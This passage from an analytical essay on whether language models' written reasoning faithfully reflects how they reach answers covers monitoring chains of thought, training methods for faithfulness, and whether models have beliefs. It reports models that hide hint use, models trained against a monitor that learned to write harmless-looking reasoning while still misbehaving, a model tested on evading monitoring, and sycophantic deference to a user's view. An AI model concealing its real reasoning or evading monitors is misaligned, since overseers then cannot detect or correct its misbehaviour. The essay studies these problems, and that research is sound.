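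They regard some kinds of unfaithful reasoning as worse than others. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which is 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy that number without mentioning the hint. They consider this actively misleading. The model may also write that the longest side is 16 cm but then use 13 and get the right answer. They call this partially useful, because the answer is correct even though the written steps would lead to 33.

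Barez and colleagues are more lenient about explanations that leave out a hidden shortcut. They class these as incomplete rather than false, and useful once someone has validated them. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who examined its internal activity found that it used something like a lookup table as well as ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. But if the model never carried a digit, its explanation was also false.

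Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the methods or safety claims depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

One reply is that an explanation can be valuable even if the model reached its answer another way. A model might recognise a disease because the case resembles one in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The explanation would still help a doctor understand and check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues answer that doctors may trust such explanations too much, and that the explanations could hide systematic errors.

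Both points seem right, but they apply to different situations. If the model cites a high white cell count, the doctor can check the blood test, so the explanation helps her regardless of what produced it. But she can't use it to predict how the model will diagnose the next patient. If the model actually relied on the type of scanner, it may diagnose the same disease in a healthy person scanned on the same machine.

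Another objection is that we hold models to a higher standard than people, who also rationalize. Barez and colleagues give three answers. In important matters, we can check what people say against documents and other evidence, but we often rely on a model's chain of thought without any such check. Training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its stated reasoning. We may inspect a model's internal activity, but we have no right to inspect a person's thoughts in this way. The first answer supports checking models' advice more carefully, but not expecting more faithful reasoning from them than from people. The other two better support a higher standard.

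### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

People can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, or having another model read it, to find out whether the model is cheating or doing something its users did not authorise. Reasoning that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour is useless for this purpose, whereas a proof can be good whatever produced it.

Barez and colleagues accept, though, that monitoring can work as long as the reasoning reveals some of the misbehaviour, and they recommend continuing to use the reasoning for this purpose. The table uses an invented example to show how much partial faithfulness can help. It compares two models that each cheat on 100 of 10,000 tasks and whose reasoning looks suspicious in 1% of the honest cases. One model's reasoning reveals 60% of its cheating, and the other's reveals 10%.

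| Share of cheating revealed | Chance of cheating if the reasoning looks suspicious | Chance of cheating if it looks innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9% |

Before anyone reads the reasoning, the chance that the model cheated on a given task is 1%. In both cases, suspicious reasoning makes it much more likely that the model cheated, so it is worth investigating. But innocent-looking reasoning is only mildly reassuring in the first case and hardly reassuring in the second.

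Attempts to improve the reasoning can make this worse. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Bowen Baker and others that rewarded models during training for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful behaviour.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said this finding came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. It also said that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their stated reasoning. The year before, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but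 "fragile".

Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were more worried about what would follow Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers of the model repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. The fear makes sense, since a model that can do more of its reasoning internally has less need to write it out.

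### Training models to give faithful reasoning

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let a reader predict the models' answers to slightly different questions. They asked a model a two-option question twice, first with a cue such as a professor's opinion and then without it. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning the first model gave with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue.

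If the professor's opinion had changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it, the simulator would usually predict wrongly. The model then rewrote its reasoning to mention the influence, and Hase and Potts trained it to prefer the new version. They also trained it not to attribute its answer to a cue that hadn't influenced it.

On a set of logic questions, this training raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, and the simulator wrongly reported an influence in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The training worked much less well for cues against an answer. For more general changes to the question, such as asking about the least instead of the most, the training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

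In an example from Hase and Potts, a user asks a model whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act a minor matter and answered "no". After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and again answered "no".

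Here, the training changed what the model wrote but not its answer. The same seems true of the cue experiments in general, because a simulator that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before. Hase and Potts acknowledge that a trained model may still defer to professors. Such a model resembles a version of Barry who admits that he expects an A because he hopes for one. He is more honest than before, but on a causal view his belief is no better justified.

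This may be enough for oversight. It would also help the recruiter, who would learn that Maria's surname had counted against her and could ignore the advice. But the recruiter would still not have a fair assessment of Maria.

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training a model's descriptions to match its behaviour from training its behaviour to match its descriptions. The second kind of training would help the recruiter more. If a model's reasoning never mentions surnames, developers could train it to give the same advice whatever the surname. The paper suggests that each kind of training helps the other, but doesn't test this.

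Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tried to make the answer depend on the written reasoning. They added three kinds of training example, which we can illustrate with the question about the main gas in the atmosphere of Mars:

- The question comes with reasoning that argues for argon, and the model learns to answer "argon".
- The question contains a misleading hint that the answer is argon, but the reasoning supports carbon dioxide, and the model learns to answer "carbon dioxide".
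- The question is missing, and the model learns to answer "carbon dioxide" from the reasoning alone.

They also used a mask to block the model's access to the question when it produces its answer. The model still has access to the question while it writes its reasoning, and to the options when it answers multiple-choice tasks.

The tests covered three fairly small models and four sets of questions. On easy science questions, replacing Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning with dots changed 4.2% of its answers before CASE and 63.6% after. Replacing the question while keeping the reasoning changed 35.8% of answers before CASE and 0.2% after. Across all the tests, CASE's average accuracy was about the same as that of the best rival methods.

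Most of the improvement came from the mask. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed 61.0% of answers with the mask alone and 7.8% with the training alone. This is partly expected from the design, since a model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has little to go on. On one set of true-or-false questions, where the mask left the statement being judged visible, replacing the question changed more of Llama's answers with CASE than without it.

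CASE therefore changes what produces the answer, but a hidden influence can still affect the answer in two ways. First, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the model's internal record of its reasoning can still contain information from the question that never appeared in the written reasoning. Second, a professor's opinion can still lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which then determines the answer. The examples with misleading hints don't prevent this, because they train only the answer, not the reasoning before it.

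### Whether a model can believe for a reason

A model can believe an answer for a reason only if it can have beliefs at all.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it doesn't inhabit the world that human speakers share. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) considers systems that process images, run programs or control robots. It accepts that it is natural to speak loosely of AI agents' beliefs, but urges caution because these systems work so differently from people.

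*Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out a simple argument on the other side. Models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so models have beliefs. But a dictionary also contains information without knowing anything. To have beliefs, a model would need internal states that are beliefs and not just stored information.

Even if models have beliefs, they may not base them on reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that they don't, because a model may solve a problem while explaining it wrongly, or diagnose a problem correctly and then fail to fix it. The paper concludes that models' outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation.

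This conclusion seems too strong. A wrong explanation shows that the model didn't rely on that explanation, but the model may have relied on something else. The woman who misdescribed how she knew her brother was angry still based her belief on his face. A failed repair may show only that fixing a problem is harder than identifying it. A model's written steps sometimes affect its answer, especially on hard questions.

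*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gives mixed evidence about whether models respond to reasons. Models were confident and accurate when they received true, relevant evidence, but inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident, although it should have made no difference.

Theories of basing also give different answers. If a model has beliefs, Turri could say it bases a belief on a written step when the step causes that belief through a settled disposition to follow such steps. Ye would also require the model to believe that the step supports the conclusion, which is harder to establish. MacFarlane ties belief to offering and accepting reasons, so on his view a model might qualify as having beliefs more easily than a dog.

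Leite's requirement may be the hardest for a model to meet, because he thinks people make a reason their own by committing themselves to respond if it fails. A model may withdraw an answer when a user refutes the reason it gave, which looks like such a commitment. But if it keeps no record of the conversation, it may give the next user the same answer and the same reason. If the councillor who opposed the bridge because of its cost repeated her argument at the next meeting, someone would remind her that her figures had been wrong.
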